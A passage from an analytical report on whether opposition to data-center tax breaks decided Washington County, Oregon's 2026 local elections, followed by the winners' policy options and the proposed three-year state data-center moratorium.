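Brannan supported the claim of widespread anger with an August poll by DHM Research, a Portland-area firm. The firm surveyed 600 registered Oregon voters from 23 to 28 July, some by phone and others through a texted link to an online questionnaire (DHM Research, *Oregon Pulse Survey*, 2026). The margin of error was four percentage points. DHM paid for the poll itself (VanderHart, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*, 2026).

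Two of the three figures in the Street Roots article don't quite match the questions:

| Question | Result | Brannan's description |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose tax breaks to attract AI data centers and the jobs they bring | 73% opposed, including 55% strongly | 73% opposed tax breaks |
| Overall impression of data centers | 71% negative, including 49% very negative | 71% opposed the facilities |
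| Support or oppose a "temporary halt" on building new AI data centers | 66% in favor, including 49% strongly | 66% wanted cities to ban construction |

The figure on tax breaks is accurate, and it is the most striking of the three because the question mentioned construction and technology jobs. The description of the 66% figure is wrong because the question was about a temporary halt, not a ban, and didn't mention cities. Someone who wants a pause while officials write better rules, like the one Hillsboro adopted, might well oppose a permanent ban. People can also have a negative impression of data centers without opposing every one.

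Two of the questions referred to "AI data centers" and followed questions about AI or chatbots, which about 60% of respondents viewed negatively. This wording and order may have raised the numbers, but probably not by much, since 71% were negative when asked about just "data centers".

Brannan called the findings consistent across parties. Majorities in both parties took the same side, but the Democratic majorities were much larger. VanderHart reported that 83% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed the tax breaks, and 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans supported a halt. Only 144 respondents were Republicans, so actual Republican support for a halt could easily be a little under half.

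The poll was statewide and has no separate figure for Washington County. The detailed results in DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) include 253 people from the three counties around Portland. Of these, 71% had a negative impression of data centers, the same as statewide, and 75% opposed tax breaks, two points more than statewide. That difference is within the margin of error for a group that size, which is about six points. Washington County voters may have been angrier than their neighbors, but the only sign of this is the crowded June meetings in Hillsboro, which aren't proof.

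The published questions also didn't measure how much the issue mattered to anyone's vote. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a national study for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance in March 2026, although AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue. Data centers are a narrower subject than AI, but the issue probably ranked higher in Hillsboro by November because the city had a local dispute that most places lacked. In August, OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026) described the backlash as a growing issue for voters of both parties in the governor's race.

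Dislike of data centers was unusually broad. "Fury" may be a fair word for what the people who filled the council chamber felt, but the poll doesn't show that most voters were furious.

### The national swing and the local issue

The national swing to the left that OPB described was large. In Texas, voters elected Democrats to the state's highest offices, ending more than three decades of Republican control, according to Hill Country News' *Democratic sweep reshapes Texas, Williamson County politics* (2026).

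Deschutes County, in central Oregon, also elects its commissioners without party labels. Before November 2026, Democrats had already won control of its commission for the first time in three decades. Bend Source's *Deschutes County Commission Goes Democrat for the First Time in Three Decades* reported that candidates without a major party's endorsement did poorly. One of the winners, a climate scientist named Collins, described the campaign's issues as affordability, wildfire and securing enough electricity for the county, according to OPB's *Early returns show a big night for Deschutes County Democrats* (2026). Democrats could evidently win control of a nonpartisan commission without campaigning mainly to stop data centers.

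But a swing from Republicans to Democrats doesn't by itself explain why a progressive would beat a moderate. Treece was not a Republican, and a voter who wanted to rebuke President Trump could have chosen either her or Fai. The swing could still have helped Fai indirectly by bringing out more Democrats, making the county party's endorsement more valuable, or making voters want someone more combative. Data centers gave voters a direct reason to choose between the two candidates, who had disagreed over a countywide pause.

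The two explanations also overlap. OPB's report on Fai's victory mentioned both the "blue wave" and a backlash against establishment politicians who had granted data centers generous tax breaks. Many voters connected the issue with party, too. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reported that 59% of voters saw support for the tax breaks as a Republican position. Among Democrats, 73% saw it that way, and only 9% thought their own party was more likely to take that position.

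Trump gave them some reason to think so. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get a big data center, "I would absolutely want it", according to Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. A Democrat in Hillsboro could therefore have seen a vote against data centers and a vote against Trump as the same vote. (Local history was less tidy. Republicans had not run the county commission for years by the time of the 17 applications, and the county reviewed them anyway.)

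### Other explanations

Immigration enforcement was also a prominent issue throughout the year. After the May primary, Oregon WFP (2026), the state branch of the Working Families Party, wrote that voters had criticized Sollman for a "tepid response" to ICE as well as for embracing data centers. The party helped build Muñoz's campaign, so it had no obvious reason to play down the data center issue. In the commission races, one candidate told Bartholomew that the county should fund groups that help affected families and look for legal ways to hold federal agents accountable. Jackson and Fai made protecting immigrants a priority.

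Living costs are a strong rival explanation and are hard to separate from data centers. In DHM Research's July poll, 76% of voters called the state's economy poor, up from 54% the previous September, and 60% said Oregon was on the wrong track. Both were the worst results the firm listed, going back to at least early 2020. That mood would normally hurt whoever is in charge, which meant Democrats statewide but moderates in Washington County, where the progressives were promising change.

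The progressives combined the two subjects into one argument. On her campaign website, *Kipperlyn Sinclair for Commissioner Washington County*, Sinclair promised to end data center "sprawl" on farmland, lower utility rates and fix a $20.5 million county deficit. Someone who voted for her because of an electricity bill might have blamed data centers for the bill, so counting that vote under only one heading would make little sense.

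Union support is a rival explanation that can't be cleanly separated from data centers either, partly because unions disagreed about them. Nationally, Levy reported, building trades unions have gained so much work from the data center boom that their members often speak up for projects at council meetings when company executives don't. In Washington County, the progressives relied mainly on public employees, teachers and service workers. Some of that support had nothing to do with data centers, as with Muñoz and strike pay. But the teachers' union was suing over the tax breaks because of school funding, so the data center issue probably strengthened some of the union support.

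Candidates' personal troubles affected both camps. Harrington's gesture embarrassed Treece, and Salgado's filming of a resident hurt his own standing. On the other side, Fai had the flag dispute, and Sinclair had a late argument over campaign finance. In a press release on 31 October, three days before the election, the county Democrats restated their support for Sinclair and rejected what they called misinformation about the campaign finance issue (Newcombe, 2026, *Democrats of Washington County Reiterate Endorsement of Kipperlyn Sinclair*). Any of these troubles could have mattered in a close race, but they can't explain the countywide pattern.

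### Which races the issue could have decided

The 373 voters who could have reversed the chair race by switching to Treece were one in 300 of Fai's roughly 112,000 supporters. The same calculation gives very different answers in the other races:

| Winner | Lead over runner-up | Share of the winner's voters who could have reversed it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Fai, county chair | 0.3 points | 1 in 300 |
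| Sinclair, District 4 (10 November count) | 2.2 points | About 1 in 46 |
| Muñoz, May primary | 5.6 points | About 1 in 18 |
| Jackson, Hillsboro Ward 1 (10 November count) | 20.2 points | More than 1 in 5 |

Data centers almost certainly could have made the difference in the chair race. If one in a hundred of Fai's voters chose her over Treece because of the issue, that would be about 1,100 people, three times as many as she needed. Some voters, such as construction workers, may have chosen Treece because of it, which would reduce the net effect. A net effect below 373 voters would still be surprising, given how many people opposed the tax breaks and how clearly the two candidates differed over a moratorium.

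Other causes could also have been decisive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that data centers gained Fai 3,000 votes from Treece and Harrington's gesture gained her 400, and that Fai would have lost if either had been missing. Both would have decided the race, though data centers gained her more than seven times as many votes. So Street Roots' claim is probably right about the chair race, but only in the sense that data centers were one decisive cause. The national swing, the unions and Harrington may have been others.

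In Hillsboro, the effect of data centers would have to have been much larger to explain the result. For the issue alone to have decided Ward 1, it would have to have moved more than a fifth of Jackson's voters to her from Garcia. That is possible, since the city had argued about little else all summer. But the sitting council had already paused applications by then, and the slate put housing and affordability first. A combination of causes seems more likely, and Jackson might have won even without one of them.

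The margins also don't follow how much the candidates emphasized the issue. Sinclair's campaign put data centers near the center of its message, with website pages for the lawsuit and for a moratorium petition, and she won by about two points. Jackson's campaign home page didn't mention data centers, and she won by 20 points. Jackson did raise the issue in person, though. OPB reported that she told volunteers in September that a data center was going up near her children's school. The races also differed, since Jackson faced three opponents within the city and Sinclair faced one in a district that includes rural areas. Still, if data centers had been the main reason the two candidates won, one would expect Sinclair to have had the larger margin.

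Muñoz's primary is better local evidence because the swing between parties couldn't decide it. But Willamette Week reported that political observers treated the race as a test of the party's left against its establishment. The unions' quarrel with Sollman remains the main reason to doubt that data centers decided the race.

### The Maryland primaries

Primaries in two Maryland counties in June 2026 came closer to a real test. In Calvert County, Amazon was considering a data center near a nuclear power plant. The county's commissioners rejected a pause on data centers three to two in April. All three who voted against it then lost their Republican primaries, according to WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries*.

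Opposition to Trump is a poor explanation for Republican voters removing Republican incumbents. The incumbents had also cast recorded votes on the exact question. But one of the winners, Jason Scaggs, was open to a data center at the plant and objected mainly to a lack of transparency, so some of the anger may have been about secrecy, which people in Washington County also complained about.

The Frederick County results were less consistent. In December 2025 its council voted to expand a data center zone by about 1,000 acres. The council president, Brad Young, finished third in a Democratic primary for two nominations, and a newcomer who opposed the expansion finished first. But Renee Knapp, who had also supported the expansion, won the second nomination. Observers thought Young did worse because voters associated the decision mainly with him.

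Money is a less likely explanation there than in Muñoz's race. A political committee spent more than $43,000 on mail supporting Young, Knapp and a third candidate, Jenn Alcorn, while the two newcomers who beat Young and Alcorn had no similar outside help. WTOP reported that Alcorn, who had also supported the expansion, said afterward that data centers were "clearly a driving issue in this race". Her view and those of activists are still only judgments about what influenced voters.

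The Maryland results make Street Roots' claim more believable, because they show that data centers can probably unseat incumbents without a Democratic wave. But they don't show that this happened in Washington County in November. Calvert County's commissioners had refused to adopt a pause before their election, while Hillsboro's councilors had adopted one before theirs. The only Hillsboro councilor seeking another term lost partly because of his own conduct. Treece's case is closer to Calvert's, since she hadn't supported Fai's moratorium, but she nearly won.

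### What better evidence would show

Comparing the vote for Fai or Sinclair in each precinct with the vote for Democrats in partisan races on the same ballot would help separate the national swing from the local issue. If the two progressives did best relative to other Democrats in the neighborhoods beside the data centers, the issue probably won them votes. Fai's results would be the better guide, because Sinclair was a Hillsboro councilor and might have done well in the city anyway. An even pattern would be harder to interpret, because lost tax revenue and higher electricity bills also affect people far from any data center, who may be just as angry about them.

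Researchers could study motives directly by surveying people who voted in the county. They should ask voters for their main reasons in their own words before mentioning data centers, and then ask whether they knew where the candidates stood. Treece's voters would be as important to include as Fai's, since many of them probably disliked the tax breaks too. A survey of 600 people could show whether data centers were among the main reasons for the progressives' success. It couldn't settle what decided the race for chair, because its margin of error would be about twelve times Fai's lead.

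## What the winners can change in city and county government

The candidates who won in November take office in early January 2027. They will have more power over future data centers than over tax breaks already approved. Five of the winners, including State Senator-elect Myrna Muñoz, told Brannan of Street Roots that they planned to rein in data centers and make the county more affordable, and many saw the two problems as directly related. Their main shared goal is the three-year state moratorium, which only the legislature can enact. Muñoz called the county "honestly a shit show right now" and hoped the group would work together to make it friendlier to working families.

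Brannan's article also described the winners as "deep in political wrangling before even taking office". Their clearest disagreements are with officials who will still be in office in January. Commissioner Jason Snider didn't support Fai's moratorium. Sinclair is suing both the city she is leaving and the county she will soon help govern. Delgado accuses Hillsboro's government, still led by Mayor Pace, of serving rich companies.

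The winners' positions aren't equally strict. Sinclair's campaign website, Kipperlyn Sinclair for Commissioner, had a page for a moratorium petition. According to Focal News, the Seeds of Change candidates opposed "unfettered" data center growth, a position that could allow some growth.

Those three will need a fourth vote to pass anything on the Hillsboro council. On siting, it could come from Council President Rob Harris. In April he asked the council to consider a temporary, renewable pause on permits for stand-alone data centers, according to the City of Hillsboro. But he wanted the pause to last initially until the governor's advisory committee issued its report, which was due in October. He may be more willing to support permanent rules than repeated extensions.

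### The 2027 schedule

The City of Hillsboro has planned a second phase of work for winter and spring 2027, when it expects to adopt design standards, update its policies on the community service fee and the enterprise zone, and carry out any changes the state makes. The city also plans to explore a program to help households with utility bills, but it has not committed to creating one.

Several other deadlines fall around the same time:

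| Date | What happens | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| By late January 2027 | Hillsboro's 180-day pause on Strategic Investment Program agreements ends | Hillsboro council |
| Early March 2027 | Deadline to fill Fai's old seat | The four remaining commissioners |
| Late May 2027 | Building pause ends, if the old council extended it by six months | Hillsboro council |
| About late September 2027 | Tax-break moratorium ends, if the legislature finishes in late June | Legislature |
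| 30 June 2028 | Hillsboro's enterprise zone expires | Hillsboro council, county and state |

Data centers can still seek property tax breaks through the Strategic Investment Program during the state's tax-break moratorium. If Hillsboro's own pause lapses in January, companies could ask for new agreements within weeks of the new councilors taking office.

### Extending or replacing the building pause

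If the old council extended the building pause to late May, the new one could extend it by up to six more months, until late November 2027. But an extension requires the city to show reasonable progress, which would be difficult if it fell far behind its spring schedule.

If the old council let the pause expire, the new one would have to start again by giving the state 45 days' notice. If it gave notice on 5 January, it could vote no earlier than 19 February. In the meantime, companies could apply under the zoning rules from October.

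A new pause would also be harder to justify than the first, and harder still if the council adopts more restrictions. The city would have to show that its existing rules couldn't prevent irrevocable harm, and those rules now include the October limits on where companies can build data centers.

The other legal ground is a shortage of public facilities, but Hillsboro's water supply wouldn't qualify. The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day, and demand on the busiest day of the year is around 30 million.

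### Stricter siting and design rules

Permanent rules don't expire, and the city can adopt them without proving irrevocable harm. The City of Hillsboro says the second set of rules could cover building height, buffers and green building requirements. The new council could also lower the limits on data center acreage or close more zones to them.

The city wants to finish its economic and environmental studies first, so it has evidence to defend the rules in a legal challenge. The studies were still under way in mid-November, and officials hadn't announced how residents could comment on the results, Focal News reported.

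The city scheduled eight weeks between publishing the first set of draft rules and the council's final vote. At that pace, it would have only until the end of March 2027 to publish a draft of the second set and still adopt it before late May.

### A higher community service fee

The council can propose raising the fee above its current maximums, but Oregon's business development department must approve the change.

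The $100 million data center with ten employees in the earlier example would avoid $5.10 million in tax over three years. If the council raised the fee from 33% to, say, 60% of the avoided tax, the city would collect $3.06 million instead of $1.68 million, and the company would still save $2.04 million. A fee close to 100% would cancel out nearly all of the exemption, and a state agency whose job is to attract business might well reject it.

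The new fee would not apply to any new data center exemptions until the state's moratorium on the tax breaks ends. Hillsboro's zone expires about nine months after that, so unless the zone is renewed, the higher fee would affect only companies that apply in between. The fee could still be worth having, because companies rushed to apply before the last deadline and could do the same before June 2028.

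Raising the fee would do little to reduce the county deficit that Sinclair wants to fix, because the money goes to Hillsboro. The county would gain more if companies paid ordinary property tax.

### Changing or ending the enterprise zone

The simplest way to end the zone is to let it expire. It will expire unless its local government sponsors apply to renew it, which would require a majority vote of the Hillsboro council. The council that takes office in January will probably make this decision, because the next regular council elections aren't until November 2028. The county, as co-sponsor, could refuse to join the application, but Hillsboro might be able to apply without it.

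Letting the zone expire would also end new exemptions for manufacturers, which have generally created far more jobs per dollar exempted than data centers have. That could be a problem for Jackson, whose platform calls for a diversified economy.

Keeping the zone but excluding data centers would fit her platform better. But the city says it can't refuse data centers that qualify, so permanently excluding them would probably require changing state law. A fee that rose steeply for sites with few jobs could discourage data centers without a change in the law.

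### Why existing exemptions may outlast a new policy

New local policies won't affect the 17 applications from the spring, because the city had to judge them by the rules in force at the time. Opponents say part of NTT's phased expansion could go untaxed until 2051. Jackson, Delgado and Russell would reach their term limits by January 2035 even if voters reelected all three.

Dirk Knudsen estimates that Hillsboro forgoes $71.0 million to $75.5 million a year in tax on buildings and another $46.3 million to $49.4 million on equipment and other movable property, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon. This gives a rough idea of how much the new council could change. Buildings become permanently taxable when their exemptions end, so local governments will eventually collect the tax on them whatever the council does.

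A new policy could affect equipment more, because replacements need new exemptions. But the phased agreements already cover some equipment that companies haven't bought yet.

Zoning could still make some of the approved exemptions worthless. A company benefits only if it invests, and it can't build on a vacant site without land-use approval. Bartholomew identified three places where the applications might lead to new data centers: farmland on Jackson School Road, farmland on Evergreen Road, and a closed corporate park building on Aloclek Drive. Unless the companies applied for land-use approval before the pause began, stricter permanent rules could keep them from building.

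This would not work as well at the seven sites that already have data centers, because companies there can probably replace their servers without applying for new land-use approval.

### The county's options and the lawsuit

Fai could propose a county moratorium again, but she would need three votes. Three votes would also be enough to make a lasting change to the county's land-use code, almost as quickly. An ordinance takes effect at least 44 days after it is introduced, which is about as long as the notice period for a moratorium.

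Fai also told OPB that she wanted to lower utility costs, but the commission has less power over those because the county doesn't set electricity rates. She could press state regulators or support bill assistance for households.

The city and county could also try to settle the lawsuit over the 17 applications. But the companies are defendants too, and they could keep defending their exemptions in court after the local governments settled. If officials canceled the agreements as part of a settlement, the companies might sue. A settlement about future applications would be easier. It could promise more public notice or a council vote on each agreement.

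Sinclair would be both a plaintiff and a member of a board the plaintiffs are suing, which makes a county settlement awkward. She would probably have to withdraw from the case or stay out of the county's decisions about it. If she stayed out of those decisions before Fai's old seat was filled, only Fai, Snider and the new District 2 commissioner could vote, and all three would have to agree.

### The seats Fai and Sinclair are leaving

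The other commissioners must appoint someone to the District 1 seat that Fai is leaving, and the appointee will serve until January 2029. Sinclair's move doesn't create a vacancy in Hillsboro, because her council term was ending and voters chose her successor in November.

The appointment could decide who controls the county commission. Neither Fai and Sinclair nor Snider and the new District 2 commissioner can fill the seat without at least one vote from the other pair.

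If the District 2 commissioner usually sides with Fai and Sinclair, the three will already have a majority, and the appointee could give them a fourth vote. If that commissioner sides with Snider, the board will be split two to two on data centers. The four would then have to agree on a compromise candidate, who could cast the deciding vote on them for the next two years.

Jackson's election may open another seat. She will presumably leave the Planning Commission when she joins the council, just as the commission prepares to consider the design rules.

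### The dispute over experience

Critics told OPB that the winning progressives lacked the experience to deal with the region's biggest issues. Some candidates had little or no experience in government and presented themselves as working-class activists. After the election, Delgado said that voters wanted change and that "our slate is prepared to deliver that change," which doesn't answer the criticism about experience.

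The criticism poorly fits several of the best-known winners. Fai has been a commissioner for almost six years, Sinclair is a city councilor, and Carpenter serves on a school board. Jackson knows Hillsboro's land-use process from the Planning Commission.

New councilors' inexperience could matter most in the legal details. The state's Land Use Board of Appeals could strike down a pause if the city missed a notice deadline or adopted weak findings. The councilors will depend on city staff to avoid such mistakes, but many of the residents who wanted change were angry at how the same staff had handled the tax breaks.

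Sam Diaz, the executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, saw the defeat of "some very established candidates" as a sign that Oregon wanted a new direction for its economy. Diaz is not a neutral observer, since he helps lead the state's coalition against data centers and his group is suing over the tax breaks. But experienced officials didn't prevent the problems the winners campaigned on. Steve Callaway, the former mayor Sinclair defeated, was on the council when it renewed the enterprise zone in 2017.

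## The proposed three-year state moratorium and its rivals

When lawmakers convene in January 2027, the winners' plan for a three-year halt on new large data centers across Oregon will compete with milder bills, including one that Governor Tina Kotek has promised to introduce.

### What the proposal covers

Tammy Carpenter's campaign announced the proposed three-year moratorium on 3 August 2026. Myrna Muñoz also supported it, and four Democratic lawmakers said they would propose it: senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi. Other backers included the Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, several conservation groups and some farm owners, according to *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (Baumhardt, 2026).

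Golden didn't run for reelection, so he can't vote on the bill. Even if the other five are all in office in January, the bill will need many more votes to reach the 31 required in the House and the 16 required in the Senate.

VanderHart described the plan as covering "new large-scale data centers", but neither he nor Baumhardt gave a size at which it would apply. Other states have defined size by electricity demand. New York passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that use 20 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature approved a halt until late 2027 with the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. A similar threshold in Oregon would let companies keep building smaller data centers, and some might try to split a large project to stay under it.

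It is also unclear how the plan would treat expansions. The environmental group Food & Water Watch, which helped organize a September rally for the moratorium, called for a halt on "new and expanding" large data centers in *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The August reports mentioned only new ones. The difference could be large in Hillsboro, because seven of the 11 sites in the spring's tax exemption applications already had data centers.

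According to Brannan, policymakers would use the three years to study the industry and write rules for it. Columbia Riverkeeper's *Take Action*, a model letter to legislators, requests time to assess the burden of additional data centers before the state allows more. Neither specifies a research program or deadlines. Maine's bill would have created a council to examine the effects of data centers while construction was paused.

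Under Oregon's constitution, a law can't take effect until 90 days after the legislative session ends unless lawmakers declare an emergency. If they finished in late June 2027 without declaring one, the moratorium could start no earlier than late September. That would be more than a year after its supporters announced it, which would give companies plenty of time to apply before it began.

Companies rushed to apply for exemptions in Hillsboro before the state's tax-break moratorium began, and developers in Salem submitted plans for a data center just before the city council met to consider a pause. Hillsboro limited such a rush by giving one day's notice of its vote. The legislature can't easily limit a rush that way because the bill's sponsors have already publicized it, so the treatment of pending applications could matter as much as the length of the pause.

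### The case for a statewide pause

Supporters argue that Oregon doesn't yet know what data centers cost it, and state officials have partly confirmed this. At a legislative hearing on 8 September, the consulting firm ECOnorthwest estimated that Oregon had 144 data centers but said such counts were uncertain because the term is loosely defined. (OPB has used a figure of about 125.) Chris Allanach, who leads the Legislative Revenue Office, said the state needed far more research before it could speak authoritatively about data centers and taxes, according to States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). But he called the widely reported figure of $450 million in annual tax breaks "pretty close".

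This is a good argument for collecting better data, but lawmakers could require existing data centers to report their water use, power use and tax savings while construction continued. To justify stopping construction, supporters also need to show that mistakes made in the meantime would be hard to undo.

A data center on farmland is close to permanent, and some of the tax agreements from the spring run for decades. Electricity rates are easier to correct. Portland General Electric began charging new rates on 8 July, with an average increase of 29% for large users, according to *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (Megaw, 2026).

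Supporters have a stronger argument about time. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition, who spoke at the September rally, said rural communities hadn't been able to update their codes for data centers. "Only the state can give us enough time," she said. A local moratorium can be short and requires legal findings that a small planning department may struggle to write. The legislature could give every city and county three years at once.

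A statewide pause would also stop developers from moving between Oregon communities. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* warns that city and county moratoriums may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections. Political consultant Doug Moore had the same worry about restrictions in Hillsboro and the state's poorest regions.

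Officials in some of those regions don't want the state's protection. David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commission in eastern Oregon, said of data centers on private land, "This should be left to the counties to decide what to do." One of his predecessors, Jim Doherty, a Republican rancher, disagreed and spoke at the rally, according to *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026). Doherty thought the issue united rural and urban Oregon.

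### Would the projects move to dirtier states?

Some people who are skeptical of data centers still oppose a long pause. According to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026), they worry privately that companies would build in states that let them use coal and natural gas. That would be worse for the climate, they say, and would leave Oregon with no voice in shaping the industry. (The Portland Focal is part of Focal News and doesn't name the reporters of these articles.)

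Some projects probably would move. The most mobile are hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that companies such as Amazon build for their own online services, because many of their customers are far away. Most of Oregon's hyperscale centers are in the east of the state. Hillsboro's data centers are harder to replace with sites in another state because many serve nearby technology companies or depend on the undersea cables.

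The AI Now Institute's point about local moratoriums also supports the objection, because a developer that will cross a city boundary to avoid a pause may also cross a state boundary. One answer is a national pause, and the institute lists a proposal for one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Without a national pause, Oregon's would work best if other states acted too. Fifteen other states had proposed moratoriums in the year before August, but only New York had passed one. The states still open to data centers may not be the ones with clean power.

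Whether a move would raise emissions depends on the source of the extra electricity. The Northwest may face an energy crisis because data center demand is growing faster than the region's supply, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). In a shortage, a new data center could use clean power that would otherwise have gone to homes and businesses, and utilities might burn more gas to replace it. Building in Oregon is clearly better for the climate only if the company adds enough new clean power to cover its demand.

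Exempting such projects from the pause would answer much of the objection, and so would requiring clean power without a pause. The skeptics warned, though, that "extreme regulations" could also drive companies away. Lawmakers who reject the moratorium because it could drive companies away would need to consider the same risk in their own bills.

The claim that Oregon would have no voice is overstated. The state would keep its authority over existing data centers and could set the terms for resuming construction. Oregon has more hyperscale sites than any state except Virginia, according to a Harvard study cited by The Portland Focal. But it would lose influence over projects that moved elsewhere, along with their construction jobs and future taxes, and those companies might not return after three years.

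### Kotek's position, from January to November

Kotek first hoped to wait for expert advice. On 20 January she created a seven-member Data Center Advisory Committee and gave it until October to report (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee*). On 2 July she said Oregon "needs to stop being a cheap date" for data centers but declined to say what rules she wanted (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregon governor says state is a 'cheap date' for data centers*).

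At the end of July, Governor Kotek intervened in a single project, ending the planned sale of about 32 acres of state land in Salem for a data center. Her office wrote in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land* that decisions about state land should serve the state's long-term interests. Developers then submitted plans for privately owned land, so it is unclear whether her decision stopped the project.

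On 7 August Governor Kotek supported moratoriums set by local governments. She said in her office's *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that these should last until the state could review the committee's findings and the legislature could consider new laws. Her Republican opponent in the governor's race, state senator Christine Drazan, also thought communities should be able to refuse data centers but opposed an "arbitrary moratorium", OPB reported later that month.

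Kotek went further on 8 September, saying at the rally outside the Capitol that she supported a moratorium until "any data center development is done on our terms", according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She wanted the legislature to pass one in 2027. Within hours, Drazan announced that she also supported a moratorium, according to Dake and VanderHart's *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (2026).

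The election probably influenced the timing. The week before, Drazan had launched an advertisement suggesting that Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet for data centers", and the DHM Research poll in August had found strong support for a temporary halt. Kotek had also planned to wait for her committee, which hadn't yet published findings.

The same day, she ordered state agencies to pause unapproved requests to buy, lease or otherwise use state property for data center projects. The order lasts until 1 July 2027 unless the governor or legislature acts sooner. *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, says the state "currently lacks authority" to impose a statewide moratorium. More precisely, that authority belongs to the legislature, not the governor.

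Her order probably had little effect on construction. A spokesman couldn't say how many projects it covered, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). Morrow County's planner, Tamra Mabbott, told Sierra that she didn't think any of the data centers planned there involved state land. But the order also covers easements and rights-of-way, so it could delay a project on private land that needs a power line or water pipe across state property.

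By late November, Kotek had urged lawmakers to pass data center reforms within the first 60 days of the session. The Portland Focal reported that her own bill would set requirements for water use, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity, a list that doesn't include a moratorium. Her staff met online with lawmakers in November but gave them no specifics.

### How her moratorium differs from the three-year plan

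Kotek's moratorium would end when Oregon had rules she considered adequate. The three-year plan would stop construction for a fixed period so lawmakers could study data centers before writing the rules. States Newsroom noted that Kotek did not endorse a pause as long or as broad as people at the rally wanted.

Kotek's 60-day schedule widens the difference. If lawmakers passed her reforms by March 2027, they could meet her condition for allowing construction before any statewide moratorium began. She could then keep her September promise, as she worded it, without construction ever stopping statewide. Some lawmakers expect the work to take much longer, in which case a temporary halt would be more useful.

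Carpenter and the other supporters could still accept her bill as a first step, but they would find it harder to decide whether to vote for rules that made a later pause seem unnecessary.

### The advisers' delayed report

Kotek's committee never seriously considered a moratorium. "That was not our charge," its co-chair, Margaret Hoffmann, said in August, according to States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026). Kotek had asked how data center development could continue without damaging natural resources, so the committee's decision not to recommend a pause is weak evidence against one.

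Its members included energy industry veterans, an environmental law professor, people associated with conservation groups, and Dan Dorran, a county commissioner from eastern Oregon who supports data centers. They found rural Oregon's economic case for data centers fairly convincing. Prineville's city manager told them that unemployment there was 20% after timber mills closed in the 1990s and fell to 6% after Facebook began building data centers in 2010. The data centers probably helped, but they can't explain the whole drop, because unemployment fell across the country during the 2010s.

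The committee was supposed to publish an analysis of costs and benefits by mid-September. Kotek changed the assignment, and on 11 September the committee instead posted a 20-page paper of "preliminary learnings and questions", according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). The public could comment until 24 October, as Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Governor's data center committee raises concerns about tax breaks, water use*. The deadline for final recommendations moved from October to the end of the year.

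A spokesperson for Kotek defended the delay, saying the state needed to get the policy right. But because of the delay, voters chose a governor and legislators without the official analysis they had been promised, and lawmakers started drafting bills without the committee's advice.

By 2 December, the committee had recommended that the state halve property tax breaks for data centers, ban nondisclosure agreements, require clean energy and detailed water reporting, and create an office to oversee the industry, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). It also recommended protecting prime farmland and setting the clean energy requirement at 100%. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026) reported that data centers already use a quarter of Oregon's power. McNamara's *State Advisers Urge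 Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (2026) also reported the recommendations on tax breaks and secrecy.

The advice on water is stricter than the committee's August discussion suggested. At that meeting, members dismissed water use as a minor issue because many data centers recycle their water and use much less than large irrigated farms. They didn't discuss Google's data centers in The Dalles, which use nearly 40% of that city's water.

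Halving the tax breaks would still leave data centers with a large subsidy. If the state exempted half the property's value, the company in the earlier example of a $100 million data center would save $2.55 million in property tax over three years instead of $5.10 million. The county and schools would each receive part of the extra tax.

### Industry, business and labor

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group led by Amazon, Google and other operators, ran advertisements in the fall about the industry's economic contribution and its commitment to energy efficiency. At the September hearing, Courtney Lee, an Amazon policy manager, called data centers "critical to how we live and work" and said the company had invested billions of dollars in rural communities.

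Lee made several claims about the environment as well:

- An Amazon data center uses less water than the local agriculture industry.
- Amazon has invested in new solar and wind projects in the region.
- It pays for improvements to the electrical system so that other customers' rates don't rise.
- It runs its backup diesel generators for only about 12 hours a year, for testing and maintenance.

The water comparison proves little, because it measures one data center against an entire industry in a farming region. Doherty also doubted the generator figure and said he believed Amazon ran its generators far longer. He worried that Amazon's water use was concentrating nitrates in already contaminated groundwater. Public reporting could settle much of this argument. Another Amazon representative, Sheena Sharma, wouldn't say how many of the company's Oregon data centers were for generative AI.

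Newer designs can use much less water. A representative of Verrus, the developer of the Salem project, said its campus would use about as much water each year as three sit-down restaurants, according to OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026). If that is accurate, a rule based on water use, unlike a moratorium on all large data centers, would treat the Salem project very differently from Google's site in The Dalles.

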